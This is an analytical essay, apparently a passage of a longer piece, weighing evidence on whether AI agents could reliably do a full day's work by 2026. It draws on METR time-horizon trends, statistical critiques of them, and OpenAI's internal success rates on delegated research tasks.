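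A better reply is that the success rate a user needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A reader who commented under Marcus's essay wrote that a model with 50% success on long tasks can be transformative for a developer who checks every result and throws away the bad ones, but is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Kwa similarly wrote in a note for METR that tasks where errors are serious and the results are hard to check are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%.

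Models could already do well over a day's work on tasks that software can check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that when progress is easy to verify, such as when rebuilding an existing program, agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that this works best for software that agents can improve piece by piece because it involves many separate chores. Distributed systems and software that relies on complex algorithms are harder to build that way.

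However, checking and retrying has a limit. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that models never complete about a third of the tasks at their 50% horizon, as METR had found with GPT-5. Unlimited retries would therefore raise a model's success rate at that horizon from a half to about two thirds. A person still has to identify and do the remaining third.

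### Would the faster doubling last?

By early 2026 few people disputed that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but some forecasters expected the old seven-month doubling time to return. They attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which in 2024 used only a small share of AI companies' computing power. The companies could therefore increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power, which had been growing three- to fourfold a year. These forecasters expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

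Marcus expected the doubling to end for more general reasons. He compared extending the trend indefinitely to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and assuming it will keep doing so until college. This is a sound argument against projections that run for decades, but it is no reason to expect a slowdown in any particular year, and Schrittwieser's projection needed fewer than two doublings.

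The measurements showed no slowdown up to spring 2026. Including that spring's models, METR's doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, almost the same as in January. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 40 benchmarks from many fields. According to Wiblin, it began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and was still doing so in mid-2026, so the speed-up isn't just a result of which tasks METR chose.

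The evidence is weaker for the most recent months. A slowdown in the last few months would barely change a trend fitted to three years of models. The highest points come from only two Anthropic models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released at about the same time, had time horizons near six hours. After Mythos, METR had no reliable measurement that could reveal a slowdown. In the summer it was therefore still unclear whether the doubling time would return to seven months, as forecast, but Schrittwieser's date no longer depended on it.

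### Did models work full days by mid-2026?

By the standard estimate, the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks passed eight hours in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. Stricter analyses of that model would move the date to March, when METR tested Mythos, still earlier than Schrittwieser projected. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are also above eight hours.

If "autonomously work for full days" only means running unattended for eight hours, the projection predicted little that was new, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 30-hour run around the time of the essay. Wiblin recounts that by December 2025, programmers were showing off games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

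The estimated success rate is lower for a day made up of small jobs. Opus 4.6 would complete a half-hour task about 87% of the time, according to its fitted curve. If failures were independent, it would complete sixteen such tasks without a failure on about one day in ten. Mythos, at about 95% per task, would do so on two days in five.

The prediction most naturally means that you can rely on a model to finish a day's work. In that sense, it had not come true by mid-2026, even for well-specified software tasks. The best model METR had measured would fail about a third of eight-hour tasks, and even the upper end of the interval for its 80% horizon was below seven hours. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 129 days from Mythos's level, it would reach eight hours around the beginning of October 2026, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

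## To December 2026: whether the task suite is sound and the trend holds for real work

Models passed the eight-hour mark on METR's tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph usually mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph can support this much larger claim only if the task suite is a sound measure and progress on it carries over to ordinary work.

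### Faults in the suite

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, so tasks that many people fail look shorter than they are. This understates the models' abilities, since a model may get credit for a four-hour task when it has done a five-hour one.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no usable completion times, so experts estimated their lengths. The problem is worst among the few tasks of eight hours or more, which now matter most.

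Automatic scoring probably overstates the models' ability. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from repairs to open-source programs, also scores code by running tests on it. Maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed those tests, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with software.

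If reviewers rejected half of the passing work on METR's tasks, Mythos's estimated success on eight-hour tasks would fall from 65% to about a third. Some of the rejected work would need only small changes, and maintainers also reject code written by people. Still, work that METR counts as a success can require more work from someone else.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to test its assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible rising curve $f$, the same for every model:

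$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

They also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty, because one task can be much harder than another of the same length. It comes from item-response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The new curves predicted results left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

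Tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This makes the speed-up of 2024 look less impressive. The horizon grew from 6.4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes with o1, almost entirely within the flat region, so a modest gain in ability could have produced that growth. But horizons grew about as fast afterwards, from 59 minutes in February 2025 to 17.4 hours in April 2026, and the flat region can't explain that. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their method doesn't use release dates.

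The finding mainly undermines comparisons such as "a hundred times better than GPT-4", because the same multiple can represent very different amounts of progress. It doesn't count against Schrittwieser's mid-2026 date, because his forecast ran from about two hours to eight, well above the flat region. It also has little bearing on what an eight-hour horizon means for a working day.

### How much errors in the human times matter

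METR's calculation treats the human completion time for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation without this assumption. The new analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If all the human times were too long or too short by the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

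The 10% would have moved Schrittwieser's date by only a month, since he needed 1.8 doublings of about six months each. The factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about seven months at his rate, or five at the rate METR has measured since 2023. That factor is a bigger problem for a claim about a working day, because a measured horizon of eight hours could really be as short as three and a half hours or as long as 18.

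ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and asked METR for the data. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports.

The 80% horizons may be off by more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another statistical critique, estimates that they are about ten times too high. According to the critique, METR's method gives the horizon for a task of typical difficulty, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A tenfold error is a little over three doublings, so it would shift forecasts by only about a year. But it would cut Mythos's 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to 19 minutes, which would seriously weaken any claim about reliable work. METR's own alternative curves made some 80% horizons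 up to twice as long, so the size of the error is far from settled.

### METR's longer tasks

METR published results from a new task suite, Time Horizon 2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new tasks take people far longer to complete than the old ones, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

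The best models' 50% horizon is now reportedly about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier measurements. The horizon would reach 40 hours in September if it doubled every 129 days from Mythos's 17.4 hours in April. Doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes gives eight hours in late February 2026, the month in which METR measured Opus 4.6. If the new tasks give nearly the same trend as the old ones, the old trend probably did not depend on which tasks METR chose.

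Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

The weakness probably arises because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A computer can check code or a proof at once, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, so there is no doubling time for judgement to compare with the one for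 software.

### The trend in other kinds of work

METR had already tried to extend its measure beyond its own suite. Most other benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate as on METR's suite, then finds the horizon that would produce the published score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when a model's horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

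Time horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So a model with an eight-hour horizon in software may have a horizon of minutes in another field, while still improving there at a similar rate.

Benchmarks in other fields share many of the faults of METR's suite. AI companies have a better source in the work their own staff hand to agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The top two rows below show the results, as listed in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The bottom two rows are rough estimates from those results, made by placing each group of tasks at its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours)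 and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. This rate is close to METR's trend, but the horizon started from a much lower level. The 80% horizon hardly changed, though this figure is less certain because it lies far outside the task lengths OpenAI reported.

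The improvement may not all come from better models. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers may have learned which jobs to give to agents. But they may also have begun to delegate harder ones, which would hide some of the progress.

The type of work also matters a great deal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over jobs this different.

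For *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each session as a success or failure and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. Nobody timed a human on these tasks, so errors in the estimated lengths could be large. OpenAI also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could have raised or lowered the success rate.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting those assisted successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length.

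Agents do run for full days. In October, each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before. But running time doesn't show how much of the output was good.

### Naam's argument that real horizons are far shorter

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these data to attack forecasts based on METR's trend. He compared horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with those extrapolated from METR's trend. For 1 September, he put the extrapolated horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When he matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

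Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The rough calculation above supports him on the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon grew at a rate much closer to METR's.

One of the three replies he records from critics is that his METR-style horizons are not METR measurements. He converted them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which contains no data on how long tasks take humans. Such a conversion has to estimate the relationship from models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, then extend it to newer models. The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. Mythos's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April, and doubling every 129 days would bring it to about seven hours by September, which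 is still some 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The gap at 50% success doesn't depend on the index. A horizon of a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. The conversion therefore exaggerates Naam's largest ratios, but the gap exists without it.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google seems too small to explain the factor of 33. Its models had the longest horizons in the spring, and Mythos's 80% horizon was more than three times GPT-5.4's. Naam's matched comparison should also already remove most differences between companies.

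Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. According to The Rundown AI, the company's own index showed Claude leading 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the share can't be converted into a time horizon. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on real work than OpenAI's.

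The last reply is that researchers may ask an agent for something nobody could do, such as finding a bug that isn't there. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were like this, the implied 80% horizon for October would rise from 16 minutes to 33. If 40% were, it would still be only 2.4 hours. The objection is reasonable, and 80% horizons are sensitive to impossible tasks, but closing the gap would require an implausible number of them.

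### Whether the two kinds of data measure the same thing

The ratios make the disagreement look larger than it is. Mythos had about an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task in METR's suite, while OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real tasks of about that length. That difference of 34 percentage points is big, but it turns into a factor of ten or more in the horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If METR's 80% horizons are ten times too high, that error alone would account for much of Naam's gap.

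The two measures also treat human help differently. METR's agents get complete instructions and work alone. OpenAI's researchers can step in at any time, perhaps because they changed their minds or left something out of the request. The task then no longer counts as an unassisted success, though some of those agents might have finished without help.

The most important difference may be whose working time each measure is based on. METR times newcomers, who in its small experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would need, a task it rates at two hours could take 10 to 36 hours by METR's measure. That would be enough to explain most or all of the eighteenfold gap at 50% success. This is a guess, because OpenAI's description mentions only the time "a human" would take.

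It still wouldn't make the popular reading of Schrittwieser's prediction correct. An employer who hears that AI can work a full day thinks of a day's work by someone who knows the job. On the curve through OpenAI's October figures, agents would complete about 30% of eight-hour research tasks without help. If the 50% horizon on these tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach eight hours around July 2027, a year after Schrittwieser's date.
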